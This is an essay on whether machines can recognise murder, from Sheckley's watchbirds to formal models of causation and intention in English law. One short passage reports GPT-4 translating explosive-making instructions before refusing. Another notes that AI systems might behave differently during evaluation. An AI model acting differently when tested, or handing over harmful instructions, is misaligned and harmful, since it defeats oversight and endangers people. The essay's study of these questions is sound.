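But the harm a rigid rule can do varies with the rule. If the park keeper turns away the memorial, the town loses a monument, whereas the surgeon's patient dies. Human officials can also soften a bad result. A constable can let the passenger sleep, a prosecutor can drop the case, and a government can pardon, but nobody can appeal against a watchbird's electric shock. The main benefit of a rigid rule is predictability, which requires the rule to stay the same. The watchbirds kept changing theirs, so they did the harm of a rigid rule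 without providing that benefit.

A designer also cannot write every part of the definition as a firm rule. Schauer points out that some laws are so vague that they have no clear core. Until the state's highest court struck the law down in 1998, Montana only required drivers to keep to a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed. A legislature can replace that kind of rule with a number, but it is hard to see what number could replace "reasonable force" in the law of self-defence. The word "unlawful" in the definition of murder partly depends on that law.

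### Moral principles and their exceptions

Moral principles may not settle when a machine should make an exception to a legal rule, because they can have exceptions too. In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a list of basic duties, which include keeping promises, being just and not causing harm. He called them *prima facie* duties because each one always counts, but a conflicting duty can outweigh it. He didn't think it useful to look for principles without exceptions about what to do overall. In the case of the conjoined twins, his list would give a machine only the considerations the judges already knew, that Mary's death counts against the operation and Jodie's survival counts in favour.

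John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody can reduce a good person's moral outlook to a code. However subtle the code, he wrote, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". He thought good people learn to see what a situation requires instead of working it out from universal principles.

Jonathan Dancy has developed the most radical version of this view, known as *moral particularism*. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on it begins from the claim that reasons change with their context. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks the same is true of moral reasons. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is a torturer at work.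 If a man is cutting into someone's body, that is normally an excellent reason to stop him, but in an operating theatre it is a reason to leave him alone.

Generalists, who think morality does depend on principles, can reply by writing the context into the principle. The machine should stop anyone who cuts into another person, unless the one cutting is a surgeon, the patient has agreed, and so on. Dancy says this process "has no obvious stopping point". He adds that even a finished principle would not be a reason, only a guarantee that there is a reason somewhere inside it. A promise is a reason to act, for example, but the fact that nobody forced me to make it is only a condition for the promise to count. He may well be right, but a guarantee should be enough for an engineer, for whom the lack of a stopping point is a much bigger problem.

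Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the process must stop somewhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). They point out that even if reasons change with context, the changes could follow rules. They also argue that a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of features mattered and affected one another in regular ways. Critics reply that this exaggerates how reliable wise people are, since even they may fail in completely new situations.

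Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to see some principles as anything but invariant, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. That principle counts against the farmer's use of the whip, although the whipping wasn't murder.

Brad Hooker objects to particularism partly on the practical ground that people need to be able to rely on one another, which is harder if nobody commits to any principles. Schauer makes a similar point about predictable rules. But Hooker also accepts that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and judgment. A machine with a perfect list of moral rules might therefore still apply them badly.

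I think the generalists have the stronger case that morality has patterns, mainly because people learn from old cases how to judge new ones. But McKeever and Ridge's argument, if it works, shows only that a finite set of principles exists. Nobody has written those principles down, so a watchbird's designer can't install them.

### A word that contains a verdict

"Murder" is apparently what philosophers call a *thick* term, a word such as "courageous" or "generous" that seems to describe and evaluate at the same time. "He murdered her, but he did nothing wrong" sounds like a contradiction, while the same sentence with "killed" could be true of a surgeon whose patient dies. When Gelsen asks why the watchbirds stop fishermen, Macintyre reports the judgment people have made about killing fish. He replies that fish and animals are living organisms too, and "We just don't think that killing them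 is murder."

If murder means wrongful killing, a machine that looks for murder needs a theory of wrongness, or a substitute for one, to separate wrongful killings from others. The legal definition replaces "wrongful" with "unlawful", which helps because legislators and judges have written down many of their judgments about which killings qualify.

Pekka Väyrynen, a philosopher of language and ethics, doubts that thick words have evaluations built into their meanings. People who say "lewd" instead of "sexually explicit" usually disapprove, so listeners infer that the speaker disapproves. If "murder" works this way, someone could use it simply to describe, as Sheckley's narrator perhaps does when he says that all life depends on "carefully balanced murders". The engineers would still have to identify the killings that people condemn, because those are the ones the government ordered watchbirds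 to stop.

McDowell raised a more worrying possibility, that thick concepts are *shapeless*. The acts that fall under such a concept may have nothing in common that anyone could describe in neutral terms. A shooting, a slow poisoning and the starving of a child can all be murder but don't look much alike, while a murder by shooting can look just like a shooting in self-defence.

But a machine can track something without a definition of it. A doctor can often recognise measles by the rash and fever, even though measles is the infection that causes them. Wrongful killings might likewise have reliable signs that are not part of the meaning of "wrongful". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this in its discussion of shapelessness. Someone who knew which acts an evaluative word covered might discover a descriptive pattern in those acts, even if the word's meaning contains none.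 Reflection on the concept alone probably can't rule that out.

The principle of *supervenience* also gives a general reason to expect some connection. Most philosophers on both sides accept this principle, which holds that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. If one shooting is murder and another isn't, there must be some further difference, such as the gunman's intention or an attack by the person he shot. The connection might still be an enormous list of unrelated cases, with no manageable pattern. But people who judge such cases well must be picking up on something, and it could be too complicated to write down yet still learnable from examples. Language models learn to classify moral cases in roughly this way.

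Tracking also has difficulties. The differences that matter may lie outside what the machine records, as they do with Lord Goff's doctor and intruder. Signs that work in ordinary cases can fail in unusual ones, as the brain wave did with Greco. If a machine learns from examples, someone still has to decide which ones are murder.

### Whether the machine has to be self-aware

Gelsen complains that the learning circuits give a watchbird a "pseudo-consciousness". This worry is separate from the worry about rules. A machine doesn't need to be conscious to have a good definition of murder, and consciousness wouldn't guarantee one, so a lack of self-awareness doesn't show that a machine can't recognise murder.

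Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two arguments that bear on this. Their subject is autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without direct human control, but what they say would also apply to a watchbird that gives lethal shocks. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), by the legal scholar John Danaher, sets out their argument about rules as follows:

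1. For a machine to exercise moral judgment, moral judgment must be codifiable, meaning that people could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

They rely on philosophers such as McDowell and Dancy for the second premise. They leave open what moral judgment requires instead, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think a programmed computer could have none of these.

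Danaher is more doubtful about the first premise than they are. Programmers can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of examples instead of stating the principles themselves. This reply is stronger now than it was in 2015, because language models have since learned to discuss moral cases without being given an exhaustive list of principles. Someone could still deny that these models make moral judgments, but would need a reason other than the lack of a list.

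Danaher also asks how much moral judgment matters if a machine gets better results without it. He imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but if they were accurate, it would be hard to justify insisting on the soldier. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about the facts and fewer practical mistakes, such as acting too late. A watchbird has very fast reflexes and senses, but it makes a moral mistake whenever it treats the killing of animals in a slaughterhouse as murder. Whether such a machine does better than a person overall depends on how often each makes each kind of mistake, which can't be determined by philosophical argument.

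The assumption that machines cannot be conscious is in dispute. Purves and colleagues think that most philosophers of mind agree with them, but they acknowledge that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil expect that people will one day be able to copy a human mind.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' other argument would apply even to a machine that never chose a wrong target. They describe a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but does so out of hatred, and a sociopath who follows all the rules of war without responding to the moral reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. They argue that a machine doesn't act for moral reasons either, so there is something wrong with letting it decide whom to kill.

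They don't think this objection justifies an absolute ban, because a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They also accept the awkward consequence that the objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, but not to an ordinary landmine that blows up whoever steps on it, because only the first chooses its victims. They agree that the first mine might still be better overall. The objection therefore seems fairly minor, at least when the machine's choices save innocent people.

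Other philosophers reject the objection or limit its scope. In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) uses a thought experiment about ideal warfare to argue against the main theories on which autonomous weapons are impermissible. Duncan MacIntosh thinks that deploying a robot isn't very different ethically from sending out a police officer, since in both cases people delegate a task to an agent they don't directly control. He wants to automate law enforcement as far as possible.

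Much depends on whether the machine itself does the killing. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow considers the charge that killer robots fail to respect the enemy's humanity, and notes that it is weaker if robots are only the means by which people kill. If a watchbird is likewise only a tool, the reasons that matter are those of the people who deployed it. Gelsen and the government had a very good reason, to save lives, but it could not make up for a poor definition of murder, and the surgeon's patient died. Who is responsible for the death is a separate question.

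### Recognising murder and blaming murderers

Classifying murder, understanding it and being conscious are different abilities. A machine *classifies* murder well if its verdicts match a competent judge's, including on cases that are new to it. It *understands* murder if it can also explain its verdicts and say what would have changed them. It is *conscious* if it has experiences.

People can classify acts by a moral standard without sharing it. An anthropologist may be able to predict which acts a village will condemn while privately approving of them all. Purves and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on psychopaths is consistent with the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts but aren't moved by them. Some writers use "moral judgment" to mean more than correct classification. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* uses the term for a judgment about what is right or good in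 which "thought becomes practical". A machine could correctly predict a jury's verdict without making a judgment of that kind.

Recognising ordinary murders therefore seems to need only good classification. A machine that must also handle unforeseen cases, like the first patients on ventilators, probably needs some understanding of why killing matters, or a human to ask. It doesn't obviously need consciousness. Moor (2006) divides machines into four levels of ethical agent and reserves consciousness and free will for the highest, the full ethical agent. The explicit ethical agent, one level below, can represent ethical principles and reason about them, which would be enough for a watchbird.

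Courts mostly establish intention from outward evidence, such as what the defendant said beforehand and where he aimed. Jurors could convict Greco, whose work neither excites nor sickens him, without ever having felt as he does. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities indispensable to human moral decisions, such as empathy, but a machine without a mind of its own might still be able to recognise an intention to kill from outward evidence.

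The watchbirds class themselves as living organisms by comparing functions, which they do without any awareness. Correct self-knowledge would not have required consciousness either. If their memory files had stated that a watchbird is a machine and is not alive, the engineers might have been able to switch them off.

Blaming someone for murder takes more than recognizing that a murder happened. To blame a murderer is to hold him to a standard you accept yourself, and a machine that accepts no standards can't do that. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. If so, a machine could report a murder but not condemn it. Taking blame requires another ability. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot must not only tell combatants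 from non-combatants but also respond properly when people blame it for a mistake.

The watchbirds at first interrupt murders but later punish them too. When one shocks the old man who is hunting a fly, Sheckley writes that the aggressor should get his "just desserts", and the later move to lethal shocks comes with the question "Why spare a murderer?" Punishment requires a legal authority and a chance for the accused to answer the charge, and becoming conscious would not give a watchbird either. A passer-by who sees Dinelli pull a gun on the grocer is conscious and understands murder, and he may step in to save the grocer, but he has no right to sentence Dinelli afterwards.

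## Writing causation and intention in formal terms

A designer may want a definition of murder precise enough for a computer to run, even though no definition will cover every case. Computer scientists have formalised several elements such a definition would need, usually while working on other problems. Unlawfulness is largely a matter of rules and exceptions, which programmers have been able to write as code since the 1980s. Causation and intention need different tools because they depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

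### The British Nationality Act as a program

In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting program, which ran in the programming language Prolog.

Each rule in the program has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the UK a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or has settled in the country. In the program, the conclusion is that x acquires citizenship on date y. The conditions are that x was born in the UK on date y, that the Act was in force by then, and that x has a parent who qualifies on date y. Other rules specify which parents qualify. To answer a question about Peter,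 the program works backwards through the rules until it reaches simple facts, such as his date of birth, which it prompts the user to enter.

The Act often states a general rule and then lists exceptions. The program handles most exceptions by *negation as failure*, which means that it treats a statement as false when all attempts to prove it fail. If nothing shows that an exception applies to Peter, the program infers that none does. This is reasonable only under the *closed-world assumption*, which is that any statement the program can't prove is false.

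The section on abandoned babies shows how the method can go wrong. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that used negation as failure throughout could not prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It would conclude that the baby has none, treat the contrary as shown, and refuse citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament wanted. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program rule against the baby only after the user has identified both parents and answered questions about them.

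Sergot and colleagues left people to judge vague terms. The Act requires some applicants to be of good character, and the program includes that condition in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character." Where a minister has discretion, the rule has an extra condition that the minister has decided to use it. They stressed that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning in general. They also chose an Act that was too new to have any case law, whereas England's definition of murder comes entirely from judges.

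### A murder rule with an exception

A very short program for murder might have two rules:

1. x murders y if x kills y, y is a human being, x intends to kill or seriously harm y, and nothing shows that x is justified.
2. x is justified if x is defending someone from an attack and uses force that is reasonable in the circumstances as x believes them to be.

Suppose the program is given only the fact that Greco deliberately shot a man dead. It finds no evidence of self-defence, so it concludes that this is murder. If someone then adds that the man was about to shoot Greco, rule 2 applies and the program withdraws its conclusion, although the earlier facts are still true. Rule 1 is therefore defeasible, whereas in ordinary mathematical logic a new fact can never remove a conclusion.

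Rule 1 doesn't quite match what happens at a trial, where the prosecution has to disprove self-defence once there is enough evidence to raise it. A better version would replace the last condition with "either no evidence raises self-defence, or the evidence rules it out".

Even the better version depends on how much the machine has observed. A watchbird that arrives halfway through a fight may have no evidence of an earlier attack because it wasn't there. If it treats missing evidence as proof that there was no attack, it will stop some people who are defending themselves, but if it presumes a justification until something rules one out, it will let some murderers go ahead. A logic program can express either default, so the designer has to choose one. The designer also has to anticipate the exceptions, because negation as failure checks only for those already listed.

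Governments now pursue Sadri's approach under the name *rules as code*, mostly for taxes and benefits. Catala, a programming language that French researchers introduced in 2021, lets programmers attach exceptions to a general rule much as legislators do. More recent projects have tested whether language models can translate legal text into code, with people checking the result. That could make the translation much cheaper, but the program would still need facts. A benefits office can get them by asking an applicant for a date of birth and payslips, but a watchbird has no comparable way to get proof of what a gunman believes.

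### Two gunmen and one victim

To apply Rule 1, the program must also be able to determine whether x killed y. The usual legal starting point is the *but-for test*, under which an act caused a death if the victim would not have died without it. The test works for most killings, but it fails when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him.

Let A be 1 if the first gunman fires and 0 if he doesn't, let B be the same for the second gunman, and let D be 1 if the victim dies. The victim dies if either man fires, so D = A or B. Suppose both men fire, so that A, B and D are all 1. To apply the but-for test to the first gunman, set A to 0. B is still 1, so D is still 1, and under the test the first gunman did not cause the death. The same reasoning applies to the second gunman, so the test counts neither man as a cause, even though both shots were fatal.

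The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more flexible definition in 2001. An event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some permitted way of fixing the other variables so that, without the event, the outcome would not have happened.
- The event contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette can cause a fire, but dropping a cigarette and sneezing isn't a further cause.

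Most of the difficulty is deciding which hypothetical changes to permit. The 2001 version lets us suppose that the second gunman didn't fire. With B fixed at 0, D is 1 if the first gunman fires and 0 if he doesn't, so the first gunman's shot is a cause. By symmetry, so is the second gunman's.

That much freedom produces odd results. Suppose A loads B's gun, but B never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner dead with a different gun. Under the original definition, A's loading of the gun is a cause of death, because B might have fired and C might not have. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005. Halpern tightened it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which allows other variables to be held only at their actual values.

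This changes the answer for the two gunmen. B was actually 1, so we can no longer set it to 0 when we test A alone, and the first shot by itself is not a cause. Setting both A and B to 0 does save the victim, so the two shots together are the cause and each is only part of it. Halpern thinks parts of causes often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. A program for English law could accept a part of a cause as sufficient, since the prosecution only has to show that the defendant's act was a substantial cause.

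Now suppose the first bullet kills the victim a second before the other arrives. The equation D = A or B can't represent this, so the programmer has to add variables for whether each bullet hits a living man. The second bullet hits a living man only if the first didn't. We may hold fixed the fact that the second bullet didn't hit a living man. If we then remove the first shot, the victim lives, so the first gunman caused the death. If we remove only the second shot, the victim still dies, so the second gunman didn't cause the death, although he may be guilty of attempted murder, or of murder if the two were working together.

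The verdict therefore depends partly on which variables the programmer includes. Halpern regards this as a useful feature because the variables express what people care about. He also writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one. The dependence on variables may be tolerable for a court that can hear argument about them, but it is more awkward for a machine whose variables an engineer chose years earlier.

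Lawyers have their own test for the problem of the two gunmen, the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The first shot qualifies because it is a necessary element of a sufficient set that leaves out the other shot. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which one version of this test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition.

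The same work adds a theory of defaults to the definition, because equations alone didn't always match people's judgments. In a later form of this approach, we may consider only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. This could help distinguish a parent who starves a child from a stranger who fails to feed one, because parents normally feed their children and strangers don't. But someone has to give the program a list of what is normal, and for murder that would largely be a list of legal duties.

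One of Halpern's examples bears on how a watchbird's successes should be counted. An assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard who doesn't know this puts in an antidote, and the man survives. Under the earlier definitions, the bodyguard caused his survival, because the antidote would have worked if there had been poison. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is only part of a cause. A watchbird that shocks a gunman who has already decided not to fire is in the same position as the bodyguard, and under the earlier definitions it would count as having saved a life.

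None of these definitions covers everything lawyers mean by causation. If a gunman wounds a man and somebody else then deliberately kills him, a court may hold that the later act broke the chain of causation. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) leaves this rule out because it is difficult to treat in a causal framework.

### Acting in order to kill

Hal Ashton, then at University College London, was mainly interested in intention. Ashton took the definitions from criminal law, and not from psychology or ethics, so that a programmer's idea of what an algorithm intends would have some chance of matching a court's. An agent *directly intends* a result if all of these are true:

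- The agent could have acted differently.
- The agent is able to observe or infer the result.
- The agent foresees that the action can cause the result.
- The agent aims at the result, or had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

A person can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Necessary steps towards an intended result are intended too. Ashton mentions an English defendant who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption and was still held to have intended to corrupt him.

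The second half of the last condition is meant for agents whose aims are unclear. Ashton defends it on the grounds that courts already reason this way. If a man fires a gun he knows is loaded at someone's head, he can hardly claim he meant no harm. But read literally, the condition covers far too much. A commuter knows that driving to work could kill a pedestrian and that staying at home is less likely to, so under this condition he would directly intend any death he caused on the way. Ashton notices a version of this problem, remarking that a very safe self-driving car might otherwise never leave the garage.

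*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test that does better here. Someone intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under a different action would make that action just as good for them. If the commuter could be sure of arriving at work without driving, he would have no reason to drive, so he intends to get to work. A guarantee that a pedestrian will die even if he stays at home gives him no reason to stay there, so he doesn't intend to kill anyone.

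The Law Commission has a harder example. A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the people on board, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, turns this into a choice between planting the bomb and going shopping. The insurance money is worth 100 to the man, the shopping trip is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value. If that value is −50, his options look like this:

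| What he does | What happens | Value to him |
|---|---|---|
| Plants the bomb | Payout and deaths | 50 |
| Goes shopping | Neither | 1 |
| Goes shopping, with the payout guaranteed | Payout only | 101 |
| Goes shopping, with the deaths guaranteed | Deaths only | −49 |

If the payout were guaranteed, he would rather go shopping, so he intends to get the payout. If the deaths were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb, because 50 is better than −49, so on this test the deaths are not among his reasons and he doesn't intend them. If the plane were going to explode anyway, he would go shopping and still collect the money, ending up with 51 instead of 50, so he intends the explosion as a means.

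People often have more than one reason for what they do. Suppose the bomber also hates the passengers and values their deaths at 200, which makes the bombing worth 300 to him. Shopping would be worth 101 if the payout were guaranteed and 201 if the deaths were, so neither guarantee alone would stop him. If both were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 301 and he would choose it instead. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if all of them were guaranteed, but not if any were left out. Here that set is the payout and the deaths, so the bomber intends both.

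The test also gives a sensible result for surgeons. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The patient dies, but the robot did not intend the death, because the certainty of death without surgery is no reason to prefer not operating.

### When death is virtually certain

Under a desire-based test, the bomber can truthfully say that he never intended to kill anyone. English law still allows a jury to convict him of murder, because he knew the explosion was virtually certain to kill people. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*.

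The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

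The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn said that the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. Where a defendant may not have desired the result, jurors may find intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

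Judges took a long time to settle on that threshold. An appeal in the 1970s concerned a woman who had burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three Law Lords voted to uphold her murder conviction, but each used a different test. One required death or serious injury to be highly probable, another required it to be probable, and the third required only a serious risk of it. Lord Steyn also accepted that a test of virtual certainty excludes some very dangerous people from murder. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. The crime would then be manslaughter, for which a judge can still impose a life sentence.

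In Ashton's formal version, a side effect is obliquely intended if the agent directly intends something else and either of these probabilities is above a threshold C:

- the probability of the side effect, given the action
- the probability of the side effect, given that the action achieves what the agent wants

The second probability matters if the bomb is unreliable. If it has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the probability that the passengers die is only 0.015, well short of virtual certainty. But if the bomber gets his payout, the plane must have exploded, and the probability that they died is 1. Ashton's definition follows a Law Commission draft in assuming that the defendant succeeds in his purpose, so it counts the deaths as obliquely intended. The direction in *Woollin* doesn't state that assumption, so a bomber with an unreliable bomb might have a better argument in court than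 under Ashton's definition.

A program also needs a number for C. The judges have not given one, and the choice could easily decide a case like Woollin's, since Lord Steyn thought the evidence did not make it an open-and-shut case of murder.

The formula is also stricter than English law in that the program must find oblique intent whenever a probability exceeds C, while a jury has a choice. According to a summary of a later appeal on the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's website, the Court of Appeal did not regard *Woollin* as laying down a substantive rule of law. Jurors who are sure that the defendant foresaw death as virtually certain are entitled to find intention, but the judge shouldn't tell them that they must. A designer could imitate this by sending such cases to a person, but there would be no time to do so in the second before a gun fires.

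### Intending to kill later

Ashton's definition of *ulterior intent* covers people who haven't acted yet, who are particularly relevant to a preventive machine. A person has ulterior intent now if they would intend a result in some foreseeable future situation and are already committed to acting if that situation arises. The commitment distinguishes an intention from an idle plan. The situation doesn't have to be likely, so Greco has ulterior intent while he waits for a target who may never come home.

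Ashton gives the example of two hunters who agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If they agree that he should fire even when he recognises a human being, the shooter commits murder when he kills someone, and his companion is guilty of conspiracy. If he fires without knowing what is there, he is only reckless.

English law doesn't punish every such intention. To be guilty of an attempt, a person must do something "more than merely preparatory", so a watchbird that acted on ulterior intent alone would be stopping people who had not yet committed an attempt. But Ashton points out that if a program has a fixed policy of breaking the law in some future circumstance, switching it on might already amount to an attempt, which Ashton compares to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*.

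### Automating the doctrine of double effect

Oblique intent seems to cover a doctor who gives a dying patient painkillers knowing that they will shorten the patient's life. English law protects such doctors through its rule on causation, but moral philosophers more often appeal to the *doctrine of double effect*. This doctrine permits some actions with both a good and a bad effect, provided that the bad effect is neither the aim nor the means and the good effect is important enough to outweigh it.

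Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord published a way to automate the doctrine of double effect in 2017. They expressed the doctrine in a formal logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes and intends, and used a theorem prover to check whether an action satisfies it. The action must not be forbidden in itself, and its good effects must outweigh the bad by more than a set amount. The agent must intend some good effect and no bad one, and must not use a bad effect as the means to a good one. They tested the method on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill people on the track. The agent may divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill someone else, but may not push a person in front of the trolley to stop it.

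The doctrine of double effect treats the plane bomber more sensibly than the desire-based test does alone. He doesn't intend the deaths, but the bombing is still wrong under the doctrine because an insurance payout can't outweigh them. The doctrine also differs from English law on some killings. In the case of the conjoined twins, the judges had to find a legal justification for an operation that would certainly kill Mary, whereas a program for double effect would mainly check whether her death was a means of saving Jodie. The result would depend on how the programmer described the operation. If the means is separating the girls, Mary's death is a side effect, but someone could object that cutting off her blood supply is too close to killing her for the distinction to matter.

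Somebody has to supply the agent's intentions, the forbidden actions and the value of each effect before the theorem prover can prove anything.

### Reading intentions from inside and outside

All of these methods need a lot of information. The Halpern-Pearl definition requires a model of which events affect which others, as well as the facts of the case. The definitions of intention also require a model, which must be the agent's own. Ward and colleagues use a philosopher's example of a man, Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend this death. A machine given the true state of the world but no information about Louis's beliefs would get the case wrong.

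To identify direct intent, the machine also needs information about the agent's aims. Oblique intent is a little easier to identify because Ashton's formula for it uses the agent's beliefs about probability and doesn't include how much the agent values anything. A court can sometimes apply the formula without working out exactly what the agent was trying to achieve.

This information is easier to get from software, which both Ashton and Ward and colleagues set out to analyse, than from people. Ashton argues that anyone with access to an algorithm's code can observe its estimate of a risk. Some algorithms make no explicit predictions, however, so there may be no estimate to find. No one has such access to a person's mind. Ashton quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, decided by the House of Lords in 1985, who told jurors that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" and had to rely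 on what he did and said.

Ward and colleagues also have a version of their test that uses only behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes course. They tried it on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical attention.

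The test worked less well in another trial. A user gave GPT-4 French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it translated them into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Their behavioural test matches the belief-based one only if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches plans only when it gains by doing so. This is a strong assumption to make about a language model, and an even stronger one to make about a frightened robber.

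In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a broader measure that scores AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. The average gives a level of "functional intentionality", and higher levels call for closer human oversight. They estimate that a hypothetical contract-drafting system would score about 3.0, enough for the second-highest level. They haven't validated the test, and they warn that systems might behave differently during evaluation.

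Averaging the scores also hides differences that matter to the law of murder. Oblique intent requires foresight, yet a system with no foresight could still average 3.0 by scoring 4, 4, 4 and 3 on the rest. And the score describes a system's general capacity to pursue goals, whereas a murder trial is about one death. If someone adapted the test for people, Greco would probably score high even while planning a holiday, so a high score would not show that he intended to kill.

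The behavioural test concerns particular outcomes, but it requires control over the situation. A researcher can ask GPT-4 the same question twice, changing one sentence. To test in this way whether Dinelli intends to kill the grocer, someone would have to guarantee that the grocer would die anyway, and then see whether Dinelli puts down the gun.

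## Hand-written rules, learned judgment and written principles

Designers who have settled on a definition of murder still have to build it into the machine. They can write it as rules in code, which is roughly what Macintyre's engineers did. They can train the machine on people's verdicts about thousands of cases, so that it picks up the concept without anyone stating it. Now that language models are good at following instructions, designers can also describe the concept in ordinary English and leave the model to interpret it.

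Much of the vocabulary for comparing these methods comes from *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen. In a *top-down* design, people start from a moral theory or code and work out what the machine must compute to obey it. In a *bottom-up* design, the machine acquires its standards from experience, somewhat as a child does. Wallach and Allen expected a machine to need both, because general principles conflict and are hard to apply, and because nobody can be sure what a machine has learned from experience.

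### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the most famous top-down code. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Asimov first stated all three in the story "Runaround" (1942). People still propose them as safety rules for real machines, although many of his robot stories are about the laws going wrong.

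In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually tell an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool that could damage it. Its makers have strengthened the Third Law to protect their investment, so the robot circles the pool at the distance where that law balances the weak order. In "Liar!" (1941), a telepathic robot treats hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear, which hurts them more. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots on the planet Solaria attack visitors because their owners have taught them that only people with a Solarian accent are human. This makes the class of victims too narrow, the opposite of the mistake Sheckley's engineers made.

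A watchbird under the First Law would ignore the slaughterhouse, since cattle aren't human beings. It would have trouble with the surgeon, because an incision injures the patient but stopping the operation may let him die. It would also have trouble with Greco, because a shock injures him but without one his victim dies. The First Law forbids both injuring a human being and allowing one to come to harm through inaction, and it doesn't rank the two.

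### Duties with learned weights

W. D. Ross's list of basic duties has the same gap, because Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty takes priority when they conflict. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to have a program learn such a rule from ethicists. An early program, W.D., adjusted numerical weights for Ross's duties until its answers matched the verdicts it had received.

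Their later program, MedEthEx, dealt with a single medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. That gave 18 possible kinds of case. They supplied the ethicists' answers to four of them, and the program searched for a general rule that fitted those answers.

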